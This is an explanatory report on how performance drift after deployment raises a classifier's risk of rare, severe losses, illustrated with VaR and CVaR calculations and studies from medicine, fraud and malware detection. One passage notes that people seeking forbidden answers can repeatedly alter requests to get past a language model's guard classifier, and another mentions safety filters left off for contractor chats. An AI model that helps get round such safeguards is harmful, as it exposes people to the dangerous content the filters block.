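# How declining performance after deployment changes a classifier's risk of rare, severe losses

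## What is a deployed classifier's tail risk?

A classifier is a computer program that sorts cases into two groups. Banks use classifiers to pick out fraudulent payments, hospitals to find patients who need another test, network operators to spot intrusions, and AI companies to stop dangerous requests from reaching a language model. Developers test a classifier on cases whose right answers they know, decide how readily it should flag a case, and deploy it. It then handles new cases, often for years, while the patients, customers or attackers change.

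A deployed classifier's tail risk is the probability and size of its rare, largest losses. Most of a classifier's mistakes do little harm, such as delaying an honest payment for an hour or missing a small fraud. Very rarely, a mistake does great harm, such as missing a cancer on a scan or a login by someone who goes on to shut down a hospital's network. The name comes from the graph of these losses, where nearly all of them cluster at the small end and a long, thin tail stretches towards the large end.

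### From a score to a decision

The classifier gives each case a score, and a higher score means the case is more likely to be positive (harmful, fraudulent or ill). The people who run the classifier choose a threshold, and it flags every case that scores above that threshold. A flag leads to an action, such as a blocked payment or a second scan.

Four outcomes are possible. A positive case with a flag is a true positive, and a negative case without one is a true negative. A negative case with a flag is a false positive. A positive case without a flag is a false negative, or simply a miss. Three rates summarise how often these things happen:

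- The base rate is the share of all cases that are truly positive.
- The miss rate is the share of the positives that get no flag.
- The false positive rate is the share of the negatives that do get one.

Raising the threshold lowers the false positive rate and raises the miss rate, and lowering it does the reverse. A threshold low enough to flag everything eliminates misses but maximises false positives. *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control* (Shi, Xi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that marks tumour pixels in a medical image. If the model marks every pixel, it misses no tumour pixels, but the result is useless to the doctor. The right threshold depends on how much worse a miss is than a false positive.

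From here on, this report uses one example with invented numbers. A classifier receives 1,000,000 cases a month, of which 100 are positive, so the base rate is 0.01%. Scores follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with standard deviation 1 in each group, and the mean is 0 for negatives and 5 for positives. The classifier flags cases that score above a threshold, which the operators set at 3.09. About 0.1% of negatives score above the threshold, so the classifier flags roughly 1,000 negatives a month. The threshold is 1.91 standard deviations below the positives' mean, so 2.8% of positives score below it, and the classifier misses about 3 of the 100 each month. One miss in 100 causes severe harm.

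| An average month | Flag | No flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive cases | 97 | 3 | 100 |
| Negative cases | 1,000 | 998,900 | 999,900 |

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is 99.9%. A program that never flags anything would score higher, at 99.99%, because it would be wrong only on the 100 positives. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) warns that accuracy can mislead in the same way for rare diseases, where a model can score highly by answering "negative" for everyone. The low base rate, one positive for every ten thousand negatives, also means that only about one flag in eleven is right, even though the false positive rate is only 0.1%.

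### Ranking well and being calibrated

The most common summary of a classifier's quality is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative. It is 0.5 when scores carry no information and 1 when they separate positives from negatives perfectly. In the running example, a positive's score minus a negative's score is normally distributed with mean 5 and standard deviation √2, so the AUROC is the probability that this difference is above zero, 0.9998. The AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold. If the operators moved the threshold from 3.09 to 8, the classifier would miss nearly every positive, but the AUROC would still be 0.9998.

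A classifier that outputs probabilities is calibrated if they match observed frequencies, so that about 20 in 100 patients given a 20% risk turn out to be ill. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) shows that a model can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated. Its case study is ADNEX, which estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant and had an AUROC of 0.91 in a group of 894 women. Clinical advice often sets the threshold for advanced surgery at a probability of 10%. If every probability from the model were divided by 100, the patients would stay in the same order and the AUROC would still be 0.91, but even women at extremely high risk would fall below that threshold.

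Milder versions of this occur in practice. *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence* compared five models for deep vein thrombosis (a blood clot, usually in the leg). Their AUROCs were between 0.81 and 0.84, close enough that one might pick any of them, but their probabilities differed more. A random forest overestimated the risk over part of the range, and a support vector machine underestimated it.

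Bayes' rule converts the scores in the running example into probabilities. The odds that a case with score *s* is positive are the odds before anyone sees the score, 100 to 999,900, multiplied by e^(5*s* − 12.5). The multiplier is the ratio of the two bell curves at *s*, or how much more common scores near *s* are among positives than among negatives. A case at the threshold of 3.09 has about a 0.2% chance of being positive, and a case that scores 5 has about a 96% chance. The formula uses the base rate, so the probabilities are right only while the base rate stays the same.

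### Losses, averages and the worst months

The loss from a decision is the harm it causes, given the true class of the case. A correct decision may cause none, a false positive may waste a few minutes of a reviewer's time, and a miss may cause anything from trivial to catastrophic harm. Loss can be measured in units other than money. Shi and colleagues, for example, use the proportion of true positives that a model misses in each case. A month's loss is the sum of the losses from all that month's decisions. It varies even when the classifier and the flow of cases stay the same, because chance partly determines which positives score low and which misses cause harm.

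A month's loss therefore has a probability distribution, and people usually monitor its average. *Quantile Risk Control* (Snell, Zollo and colleagues, 2022) argues that a bound on the average is not enough where the distribution of errors matters. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) calls a model with low mean error unsafe if its losses have a heavy upper tail.

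Two measures from finance describe the tail directly. Value at risk (VaR) is the loss that only a small, chosen fraction of months exceed. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss within that worst fraction. The example below gives five months of losses, in thousands of dollars, for each of two hypothetical classifiers. It uses the worst 40% of months, or two of the five.

| | Monthly losses | Average | VaR | CVaR |
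|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 8, 9, 10, 11, 12 | 10 | 10 | 11.5 |
| Classifier B | 1, 2, 3, 4, 40 | 10 | 3 | 22 |

For classifier B, the two worst months had losses of 4 and 40. The VaR is 3, the largest loss among the other three months, and the CVaR is 22, the average of 4 and 40. A and B have the same average loss, so the average does not distinguish a steady classifier from one that occasionally does serious damage. VaR is more misleading here, because B's is lower, which makes B look safer. VaR also does not depend on the size of the losses in the two worst months. If the loss of 40 had been 400, B's VaR would still be 3, while its CVaR would be 202. *Environmental contours and optimal design* (2020) raises the same objection to VaR as a design criterion, that it ignores the size of everything beyond the cut-off.

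The VaR of a loss *L* at tail fraction τ is the smallest amount *t* for which P(*L* ≤ *t*) ≥ 1 − τ. For a sample of *N* losses, Löhr and colleagues estimate CVaR as the average of the τ*N* largest, with τ*N* rounded up to a whole number. Rounding matters in small samples. The worst 30% of five months is one and a half months, which rounds up to two and gives B a CVaR of 22 again. *Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2015) describes the exact method for discrete losses, which is a weighted average. The loss of 40 counts in full and the loss of 4 counts half, so the exact CVaR is 28.

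Real applications use much smaller fractions than 40%. *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 1999) lists 10%, 5% and 1% as common choices and names each by its complement, so the "95% VaR" corresponds to the worst 5%. The paper also states that VaR is never larger than CVaR. A team that keeps CVaR low therefore keeps VaR low too, but a low VaR does not guarantee a low CVaR.

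In the running example, let the loss be the number of severe harms in a month. With 2.8 misses in an average month and one severe harm per 100 misses, the expected number is 0.028 a month, or about one in three years. If the harms occur independently, about 97.2% of months have none, so the 95% VaR is zero. The CVaR for the worst 5% of months is 0.56 severe harms, because all of the expected harm falls within that 5% (0.028 divided by 0.05). A year without severe harms is weak evidence about the tail risk, because about 71% of years would have none with the classifier working exactly as designed.

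Rockafellar and Uryasev note that the VaR of two portfolios together can be greater than the sum of their separate VaRs. Suppose two departments in a hospital group run independent copies of the example classifier, each with a 95% VaR of zero. The chance that at least one copy causes a severe harm in a given month is about 5.5%, just over the 5% line, so the group's VaR is one severe harm even though each department could correctly report zero. The CVaR of a combination is never greater than the sum of the separate CVaRs.

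Tail risk also depends on whether losses are measured per month or per decision. In the example, only about one decision in a thousand is wrong, so the 95% and 99% VaR of a single decision's loss are both zero, even if every miss is disastrous. Monthly losses are more informative when positives are this rare, but their tail is still hard to measure. Löhr and colleagues observe that estimates tend to be wrong in exactly this part of the distribution.

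### Three kinds of drift

Every figure so far depends on the assumption that cases after launch resemble the developers' test cases. Drift is a change over time in the data a deployed classifier receives, or in the relation between those data and the truth. Researchers group drift by what changes. Here, *x* stands for the inputs (the pixels of a scan, the details of a payment) and *y* for the truth (ill or well, fraud or not).

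Under covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs *x* changes, but the probability of *y* for any given *x* stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. The brightness and contrast are different, but the correct label for a pedestrian is the same.

**The base rate changes.** In label shift, also called prior probability shift, positives become more or less common, but each class still produces the same kind of inputs. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) describes a hypothetical pneumonia classifier trained on chest X-rays in August, when 0.1% of patients are ill. In January it labels 5% of patients as having pneumonia. The disease looks the same on an X-ray but has become more common.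 Lipton, Wang and Smola suspect that the true rate may well be above 5%, since a classifier trained at the August base rate should lean towards "healthy" when an X-ray is unclear.

**Concept shift**, which many authors call concept drift, is a change in the relation between an input and its correct label. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives an example in which the correct label for the same patchy haze on a chest X-ray might have been bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and COVID-19 pneumonia afterwards.

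These terms are not used consistently. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) collected definitions of covariate shift in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* and found one that requires the relation between input and truth to change and several that require it to stay fixed. They proposed using "covariate shift" only where the inputs determine the class, and "prior probability shift" only where the class produces the inputs. They hold that a cardholder's behaviour determines whether there is fraud, for example, whereas a disease produces symptoms. When pneumonia becomes more common, as Lipton and colleagues point out, a person with a cough is more likely to have it, even though the disease itself has not changed. A model that assumes covariate shift will get this wrong because it treats that probability as fixed.

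More than one thing can also change at once. Moreno-Torres and colleagues set such mixtures aside because they considered them rarer and, at the time, impossible to solve.

Drift may or may not lead to degradation, which is a loss of performance. If a classifier starts to receive more cases of a kind it handles well, its data have drifted, but it may make fewer mistakes than before. Dolin and colleagues therefore propose two separate statistical tests for a deployed medical model, one for whether the data have changed and another for whether performance has fallen by more than a margin its users chose in advance.

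## In what ways do models get worse after deployment?

Most deployed classifiers stay the same until someone updates them. Their performance declines because something around them changes. The population may change, people may adapt to the classifier, an instrument or data system may change, or using the classifier may alter the outcomes it predicts.

### What causes the decline

EuroSCORE, a formula from 1999, estimates a patient's risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes its performance on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, 4.1% of patients died and the average prediction was 5.6%. By the end, 2.8% died but the average prediction had risen to 7.6%, almost three times the true rate. Patients had become older and more of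 them had recently had a heart attack, which raised the predictions (covariate shift). Meanwhile, anaesthesia, surgery and aftercare had improved, so a patient with the same characteristics was probably safer than before (concept shift). The AUROC moved between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline, so a team that monitored only how well the formula ranked patients would have missed the growing overestimate of risk.

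Jenkins, Martin and colleagues (2021) point out in *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* that EuroSCORE II came 13 years after the original model it replaced. They add that a model can be out of date on its first day of use. If an illness becomes steadily more common over five years of training data, the model's predictions will reflect how common it was midway through that period rather than at the end.

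Criminals, unlike patients, try to escape detection. *Trident* (2026), a paper on malware (malicious software), cites research on developers who submit early versions of their malware to public scanning services and change the code until no scanner flags it. This can be worse than ordinary drift because an attacker keeps only the changes that move the scores of positives below the threshold, while a change in the population may move them up or down. People who want forbidden answers from a language model can try to get past its guard classifier the same way.

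Changes to equipment can worsen a classifier's performance as much, even when the patients stay the same. *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance* tested a commercial classifier on 55,916 past breast screens from a Scottish programme. Before the X-ray machines received a software upgrade, the classifier recalled (flagged for further tests) 8.3% to 13.2% of women each month. Afterwards it recalled 23.8% to 38.6%. Four machines received the upgrade at different times, and the recall rate for each jumped when it was upgraded, so coincidence is unlikely. The upgrade did not worsen human readers' performance.

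Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, had a similar problem with Google's mammography classifier. They ran it at 12 sites in London without letting its flags affect anyone's care, using a threshold they had set on images from 2016. In 2023 the classifier flagged 11.3% of women for recall at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human reader flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. Its AUROC was still 0.98. Newer scanners may be part of the reason for the high recall rates. In the team's older data, the classifier's recall rate was 10.9% on one newer scanner model and 6.3% on its predecessor.

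Jenkins and colleagues cite nine further cases in which a change in how people measured a model's inputs worsened its calibration. Van Calster and colleagues note that stricter measurement can also lower performance, because the model learned from less strict measurements.

A classifier's predictions can also become less accurate because people act on them. Suppose a model correctly gives 100 patients a 20% risk of a complication, and doctors respond with a treatment that halves the risk. About 10 patients have the complication instead of 20. The model now appears to overestimate the risk twofold, and anyone who adjusted it to match the new records might take the treatment away from people who need it. Reynard, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department*, expect this kind of problem with T-MACS, a tool that Manchester hospitals use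 to estimate the chance that a patient with chest pain has a heart problem. Patients with an estimated risk below 2% may go home. The researchers planned to look for a loss of calibration in about 14,000 hospital visits, but their paper is a protocol and has no results.

### How decline looks over time

Drift can be abrupt, gradual or recurring, and *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) describes abrupt drift as the easiest to detect. However, a model's errors don't always change in the same pattern as the data.

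Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) made an early attempt to map these courses in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*. They used 32 datasets: two on the weather in Basel, four on delays at hospital clinics, 15 on flight delays at US airports and 11 on share prices. They tried ridge regression (a linear method), a random forest, gradient boosting and a neural network on each dataset, and simulated 20,000 deployments for each of the 128 pairs of dataset and model. In each simulation, they trained the model on the year of data before a random launch date and tested it on data from a random later date. They then divided the mean squared error on the later data by the error at launch. They reported degradation in 91% of the pairs.

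The ratio often rose gradually, no faster than linearly. In other pairs it stayed near 1 for a long time and then rose sharply. One neural network was accurate for a year before it began to fail, while ridge regression stayed accurate on the same dataset, so the data alone can't explain the failure. Some models kept a fairly low median error while the gap between their better and worse deployments widened. This pattern is a particular problem for tail risk because it is hard to detect from the median.

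Errors can also come back down. Vela and colleagues found yearly cycles in the errors for some airports and clinics, even though the original data had no visible seasonal pattern. *Agent or Human?* (2026) used 15 months of data to test classifiers that identify code written by AI programming tools. Performance fell and then recovered without retraining. For Copilot, the dip came in the same months for models with older and newer training data, which suggests that the code from those months was unusual.

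The 91% applies only to the pairs in this study, though people sometimes quote it as the share of all machine-learning models that degrade. The study's models predicted quantities, such as tomorrow's temperature or the length of a delay, rather than classes, so they had no threshold and no misses. Vela and colleagues also kept only pairs with a good initial fit (an R², the share of variation that the model explains, between 0.7 and 0.9), and a model that starts well has more room to get worse. They left out data with abrupt changes, which probably excluded some of the most severe failures. They didn't say how large a rise in error counted as degradation.

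The "worst case" curve in their charts is also milder than its name suggests. It follows the 75th percentile of the error ratio, so a quarter of the simulated deployments did worse. This makes it a VaR for the worst 25%, rather than the usual 10%, 5% or 1%.

### Measurements in medicine, fraud and malware

In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) measured four medical models in live use at one large healthcare organisation over 18 to 24 months. Nobody changed the models or their thresholds during that time. The table gives each model's AUROC and calibration slope. The ideal slope is 1, and a lower slope means the predictions are too extreme, with high risks overestimated and low risks underestimated.

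| Model | AUROC before launch | First 6 months | Later | Slope before launch | First 6 months | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on wards | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis alert | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Outpatient diagnosis | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Risk from scans | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

The sepsis alert, which looks for a life-threatening reaction to infection, lost calibration within six months while its AUROC hardly changed. The model that used scans lost more of its ranking ability and less of its calibration. Missing inputs were associated with worse calibration in all four systems, and late data in three. For example, a sepsis alert may have to score a patient before the latest blood results arrive. Changes in patient demographics had little connection with worse calibration. These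 are associations within one organisation, so they don't prove that missing data caused the decline.

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested two versions of the sepsis alert made by Epic, a large supplier of hospital software. They used data from 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. AUROCs ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 for the 2018 version and from 0.82 to 0.92 for the 2022 version. More than 100 organisations still used the older version in August 2025. Because the study compared hospitals rather than years, it can't show whether the older version's weaker results came from its age or its original design.

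A much larger study, *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025), analysed 27.8 million observations from a model used across the US Veterans Health Administration. The model estimates each patient's chance of hospital admission or death within 90 days, and staff treat the top tenth as high-risk. Performance did not decline significantly between 2016 and 2018. By 2020, precision (the share of high-risk labels that were correct) had fallen from 18.3% to 14.3%, with about 18,000 more false positives, but accuracy had not changed notably.

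Most of that fall in precision came from the drop in the base rate from 3.8% to 3.0%. The model still flagged a tenth of all patients and caught about 48% of the positives, so with fewer positives, a smaller share of its flags were correct. For the same reason, misses fell from roughly 108,000 to 85,000. A drop in precision therefore doesn't always mean a higher risk of severe harm.

The same caution applies to PR-AUC, which summarises precision across all thresholds. In *A machine learning framework for predicting healthcare insurance claim denials*, the model's PR-AUC was 0.881 in the first month after training and 0.777 over the whole year. But the share of claims that insurers denied also fell, from 44.8% to 33.0%, which may explain part of the difference. The AUROC, which doesn't depend on the base rate, dropped by only 0.035.

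The base rate probably explains much less of the decline in one fraud detection study. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) tested a fixed detector, which scores cases by how unusual they are, over four successive periods. Its PR-AUC fell by 46%, and its F1 score, which combines precision with the share of positives caught, fell from 0.27 to 0.20. The steepest drop came when the fraud rate went from 3.49% to 3.13%. At a fixed threshold, that fall of about a tenth can lower precision by only about a tenth, so the detector had probably also become worse at telling fraud from honest activity. Retrained versions did better but also declined.

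A model's ranking of cases can improve while its predictions become less useful. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* trained a model on emergency patients from 2016 and 2017 and simulated its use over the next six years. The AUROC was 0.860 on the training data and averaged 0.875 afterwards. The average daily error in the predicted number of beds needed rose from 0.04 to 7.42, with the worst results between 2020 and 2022.

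*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) reports on a malware detector that was left unchanged while the share of malware from families it had never seen grew from 1.3% to 18%. Its AUROC never fell below 0.9986. Its threshold was meant to give a false positive rate of 0.1%, but the actual rate was 0.35% in one month and 0.62% in another. In the running example, a rise from 0.1% to 0.62% would increase monthly false positives from 1,000 to about 6,200.

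### Where models held steady

Performance often declines in these studies, but not always. On a second malware dataset, Canale found that detection held steady for four months. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* trained a separate model on each year of Hong Kong hospital data from 2008 to 2017 and tested each on patients from 2018. Even the model trained on 2008 data had an AUROC of 0.85, and the best model was trained on data from 2013, not 2017.

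Zhou, Chen and Lipton (2023), in *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time*, found both stable performance and sudden declines across six sources of medical data. At each point in time, they trained models on the data available by then and measured the AUROC in every later period. The AUROC stayed fairly stable for models predicting deaths in intensive care, deaths among people waiting for a liver transplant, or findings on chest X-rays. The intensive care and X-ray records gave dates only to within three years, which may have hidden some short-lived changes. As with EuroSCORE, the predicted probabilities may still have drifted even where the AUROC was stable.

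Models of cancer survival were less stable. In 1988 US cancer registries introduced a new set of codes for how far a tumour had spread, and the AUROC of newly trained models jumped. The registries dropped those codes in 2003, and several models that relied on them suddenly got worse. Models also trained on records from before 1988 declined less, perhaps because they could use older inputs that were still available.

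The usual way of testing medical models would have missed this. Developers often mix patients from all years and split them at random into training and test groups, so the model has already learned from the years it is tested on. Zhou and colleagues found that in most cases this gave a higher AUROC than a hospital could have got from any model available to launch at the time. Random splitting can also favour the wrong model. It gave a neural network the highest or joint-highest AUROC for breast, colon and lung cancer, but logistic regression, a simpler model, overtook it once the training data were about 30 years old for breast cancer, five for colon cancer and four for lung cancer.

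## How does drift change the distribution of losses?

Drift can change how many positives arrive, how many of them a classifier misses and how much harm each miss causes. All three affect the average loss, but the tail can change in ways the average doesn't show.

### The average monthly loss

Suppose a classifier receives *N* cases a month and the base rate is π, so that *N*π cases are positive on average. With a miss rate of *m* and an average cost per miss of *C*, misses cost *N*π*mC* a month. The other *N*(1 − π) cases are negative. With a false positive rate of *f* and an average cost per false positive of *c*, these cost *N*(1 − π)*fc*. If correct decisions cost nothing, the expected monthly loss is

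E(*L*) = *N* [π*mC* + (1 − π)*fc*].

The running example uses invented costs of $10 of a reviewer's time for a false positive, $1,000 for an ordinary miss and $1 million for a severe one. One miss in 100 is severe, so the average miss costs $10,990. In an average month, the 2.8 misses cost about $31,000 and the 1,000 false positives about $10,000, for a total of about $41,000.

More than two-thirds of that $41,000 comes from severe harms, which happen in fewer than 3% of months. In a month without one, the average loss is about $13,000. A team that hasn't yet recorded a severe harm will therefore probably underestimate its average loss by a factor of three.

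### Three routes to a worse tail

The expected number of severe harms in a month is *H* = *N*π*mh*, where *h* is the share of misses that are severe. If the harms occur independently, their number follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. The chance of a month with no severe harms is e^(−*H*), and the chance of a year with none is e^(−12*H*).

Because *H* is a product, multiplying any one of the base rate, the miss rate or the share of severe misses by the same factor has the same effect on the chance of a severe harm. The table shows the effect in the running example when each one alone rises about 6.5-fold.

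| | Positives a month | Miss rate | Severe harms per 100 misses | Misses a month | Flags a month | Chance of a severe harm within a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 100 | 2.8% | 1 | 2.8 | 1,098 | 29% |
| More positives | 646 | 2.8% | 1 | 18.1 | 1,628 | 89% |
| Weaker scores for positives | 100 | 18.1% | 1 | 18.1 | 1,083 | 89% |
| Costlier misses | 100 | 2.8% | 6.5 | 2.8 | 1,098 | 89% |

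The risk is the same in the last three rows, but a team is much more likely to notice it in some than in others. When positives become more common, as pneumonia does in winter, the classifier raises about 530 more flags a month, and reviewers find many more correct flags. When positives start to score lower, the classifier raises only about 15 fewer flags a month. Chance alone gives the monthly total a standard deviation of about 33, so nobody is likely to notice the drop.

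Misses can become costlier without any change in the classifier's output. For example, a bank might raise its limit on instant transfers, so that a fraud that would have taken $10,000 can now take $65,000. The same payments get the same scores, and every measure of the classifier's performance stays the same. Only someone who records the loss from each miss can detect the change. Counting severe losses isn't always enough, because they can grow larger without becoming more frequent.

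### Weaker scores for positives

A fairly small change in the scores can produce the 18.1% miss rate in the table. Suppose the positives' mean score falls from 5 to 4, perhaps because fraudsters have learned to make their payments look more ordinary, while the negatives' scores and the threshold of 3.09 stay the same. The threshold is then 0.91 standard deviations below the positives' mean instead of 1.91, and 18.1% of a normal distribution lies below that point.

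| | Mean score 5 | Mean score 4 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.9998 | 0.9977 |
| Accuracy | 99.900% | 99.898% |
| Average misses a month | 2.8 | 18.1 |
| 99th percentile of monthly misses | 7 | 29 |
| Chance of a severe harm within a year | 29% | 89% |
| Average monthly loss | $41,000 | $209,000 |

The AUROC hardly changes because it compares each positive with a random negative, and a typical negative scores about 0. A positive that scores 3 still outranks 99.9% of negatives, but the classifier misses it because 3 is below the threshold. Accuracy hardly changes because 15 more errors in a million decisions lower it by only 0.0015 percentage points.

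The 99th percentiles come from Poisson distributions with means of 2.8 misses a month at launch and 18.1 after the drift. The share of months with more than seven misses rises from about 0.8% to 99.7%.

Each further drop of the same size in the positives' mean score adds more misses than the last, at least until the classifier misses most positives. As the mean falls from 5 to 4.5, 4 and 3.5, average monthly misses rise from 2.8 to 7.9, 18.1 and 34.1. The increases grow because the positives' scores follow a bell curve, and each drop brings the thick middle of the curve closer to the threshold. Extrapolating from misses in the first few months of a steady drift will therefore tend to underestimate later misses.

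The mean number of severe harms in the worst 5% of months (the CVaR) rises from 0.56 to 1.31, a smaller proportional increase than in the mean across all months. After the drift, about 17% of months have at least one severe harm, so much of the extra harm falls outside the worst 5%.

### Bad months at unknown times

A classifier's performance may dip and then recover, as the programming-tool classifiers' did. Suppose that in the running example, the positives' mean score is 5 for nine months of the year and 4 for the other three. The average number of misses per month is then (9 × 2.8 + 3 × 18.1) / 12, or about 6.6.

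If the classifier missed 6.6 positives a month at a constant rate, the variance would also be 6.6, because the variance of a Poisson distribution equals its mean. When the rate itself varies, its variance adds to this:

variance of misses = average rate + variance of the rate.

The rate is 2.8 with probability 3/4 and 18.1 with probability 1/4, so its variance is 3/4 × 1/4 × (18.1 − 2.8)², or about 44. The total variance of monthly misses is about 51, nearly eight times what a constant rate would give, and the 99th percentile is 26 instead of 13. A team that planned its reserves or emergency staff from the yearly average would prepare for 13 misses in a very bad month, but months at the higher rate average about 18.

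The timing matters because the team doesn't know which months will be bad. If it did, it could anticipate the extra variance by preparing for 7 misses in each good month and 29 in each bad one.

Over a whole year, the effect of drift depends on whether the number of bad months varies from year to year. With exactly three bad months every year, the yearly number of severe harms has the same distribution as it would at a constant rate. If half of all years have no bad months and the other half have six, the average stays the same, but the chance of at least one severe harm in a year falls from 55% to 50%, while the chance of three or more rises from 4.7% to 6.9%.

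### One fault, many cases

Real misses often share a cause, though so far we have assumed that they are independent once the miss rate is known. An attacker who finds a payment pattern that scores below the threshold will use it again, and a broken data feed affects every case that depends on it.

Suppose the running example still averages 2.8 misses a month, but they come in batches of ten that arrive independently at a rate of 0.28 a month. The variance of monthly misses rises from 2.8 to 28, and the 99th percentile rises from 7 to 20. Yet 76% of months have no misses, compared with 6% when misses are independent, so the classifier looks better in most months.

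If the ten misses in a batch also share an outcome, so that 1% of batches cause ten severe harms each, the chance of any severe harm within a year falls from 29% to 3%. The expected number of harms doesn't change, and the CVaR for the worst 5% of months stays at 0.56 because all of the harm falls within those months. For the worst 0.1% of months, the CVaR rises from about 1.4 severe harms when outcomes are independent to 10 when each batch shares an outcome. A team worried about shared faults therefore has to calculate CVaR over a much smaller tail than 5%.

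The longer a fault lasts, the larger the batch becomes. *Compound AI System Reliability* (2026) examined 150 incidents in deployed AI systems. In 51% of them, the system passed its health checks while producing wrong outputs. People took an average of 4.2 days to find these silent failures, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. In the running example, a fault that silently gave every case a low score for 4.2 days would let about 14 positives through, compared with 0.03 for 12 minutes without the classifier. The 4.2-day average covers only failures that someone eventually found, so the true figure is probably higher.

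Some failures last for years. The UK's financial regulator, the FCA, fined Starling Bank £29 million for failings in its financial crime controls. In January 2023 the bank discovered that since 2017 its automated system had been checking customers against only a fraction of the list of people under financial sanctions. The bank grew from about 43,000 customers in 2017 to 3.6 million in 2023, so the number of people going through the faulty check rose about 84-fold.

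A safeguard can also be absent for a whole group of users. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an example from a language model company. Contractors are probably less likely than the public to ask for help with a weapon, but a filter that is off misses any dangerous request they make.

Shared faults matter even more to insurers and others who bear the losses of many organisations. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) uses the term accumulation risk for losses that hit many customers together, for example because an application developer introduces a bug or a bad setting. It notes that most developers keep backups with other AI providers, which limits the damage from one provider's failure. However, a backup helps only if someone notices that the main system has failed, which is hard when the failure is silent.

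Nobody yet knows how strongly such losses cluster. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026), which proposes modelling the costs of AI software as insurance claims, notes that there are no historical data on AI catastrophes from which to estimate this, and suggests using cloud outages and faulty model updates as substitutes. Until better data exist, a batch size such as ten is an assumption, and people who use one should test how much their estimate of tail risk depends on it.

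### CVaR as a limit on some kinds of drift

CVaR can also be read as the worst average loss under limited drift. Suppose drift changes how common each kind of case is, but not the classifier's average loss on each kind. If no kind can become more than 1/α times as common as it was in the test data, the worst average loss that drift can cause equals the CVaR at tail fraction α.

Londschien (2026), in *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts*, gives a version for a finite number of kinds. If kind *e* has an average loss of *z*ₑ and made up a share *p*ₑ of the old data, then

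CVaR = the maximum of Σ *q*ₑ*z*ₑ, where Σ *q*ₑ = 1 and 0 ≤ *q*ₑ ≤ *p*ₑ/α.

Here *q*ₑ is the new share of kind *e*. The maximum comes from giving the kind with the highest loss the largest share allowed, then doing the same for the kind with the next highest loss, and so on until the shares add up to 1.

We can see why this works by treating classifier B's five monthly losses (1, 2, 3, 4 and 40) as the average losses on five equally common kinds of case. With α = 40%, each kind can grow from 20% of cases to at most 50%. In the worst mix, half the cases are the kind that averages 40 and half are the kind that averages 4, for an overall average loss of 22. With α = 30%, each kind can grow to at most two-thirds of cases, and the worst mix has an average loss of 28. These averages are also B's exact CVaRs for those fractions, because averaging the worst 40% of cases is the same calculation as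 letting the worst cases become 2.5 times as common.

In *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024) use the same identity to test a model before launch. They look for the highest average loss among groups that make up at least a share α of the data. If such a group became the whole population, it would be at most 1/α times as common as before.

In the running example, suppose 90 of the 100 monthly positives are familiar cases, which the classifier misses 1% of the time, and the other 10 are unusual cases, which it misses 19% of the time. The overall miss rate is then 2.8%, the same as at launch. If the share of unusual cases could at most double (α = 50%), the overall miss rate could rise to 4.6%. If their share could grow tenfold (α = 10%), every positive could be unusual, and the miss rate could reach 19%.

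A team can also start from the highest loss it would accept and work backwards to α. If it could tolerate a miss rate of 10%, α here is 20%, because the miss rate reaches 10% when the unusual kind has become five times as common and makes up half the positives. Li and colleagues call this value of α a certificate of robustness. A smaller α is better because the model then performs acceptably even on small groups.

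The result depends on how finely one divides cases into kinds. If every case is its own kind, the worst mix contains as many of the classifier's missed cases as possible. At α = 10%, this raises the limit in the running example from 19% to 28%. Broad categories can hide a weakness. When Li and colleagues examined a model that recommends doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, its errors varied much more between groups defined by both age and race than between groups defined by either alone. They suggest setting α based on the size of the smallest group for which the model should work well. For warfarin patients aged 50 or over, the smallest racial group made up 5% of the data.

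A team also has to estimate the average loss for each kind of case, because each case in the data shows only one loss. Li and colleagues train a second model to predict the loss from a case's characteristics, then correct for the errors this model introduces into the CVaR.

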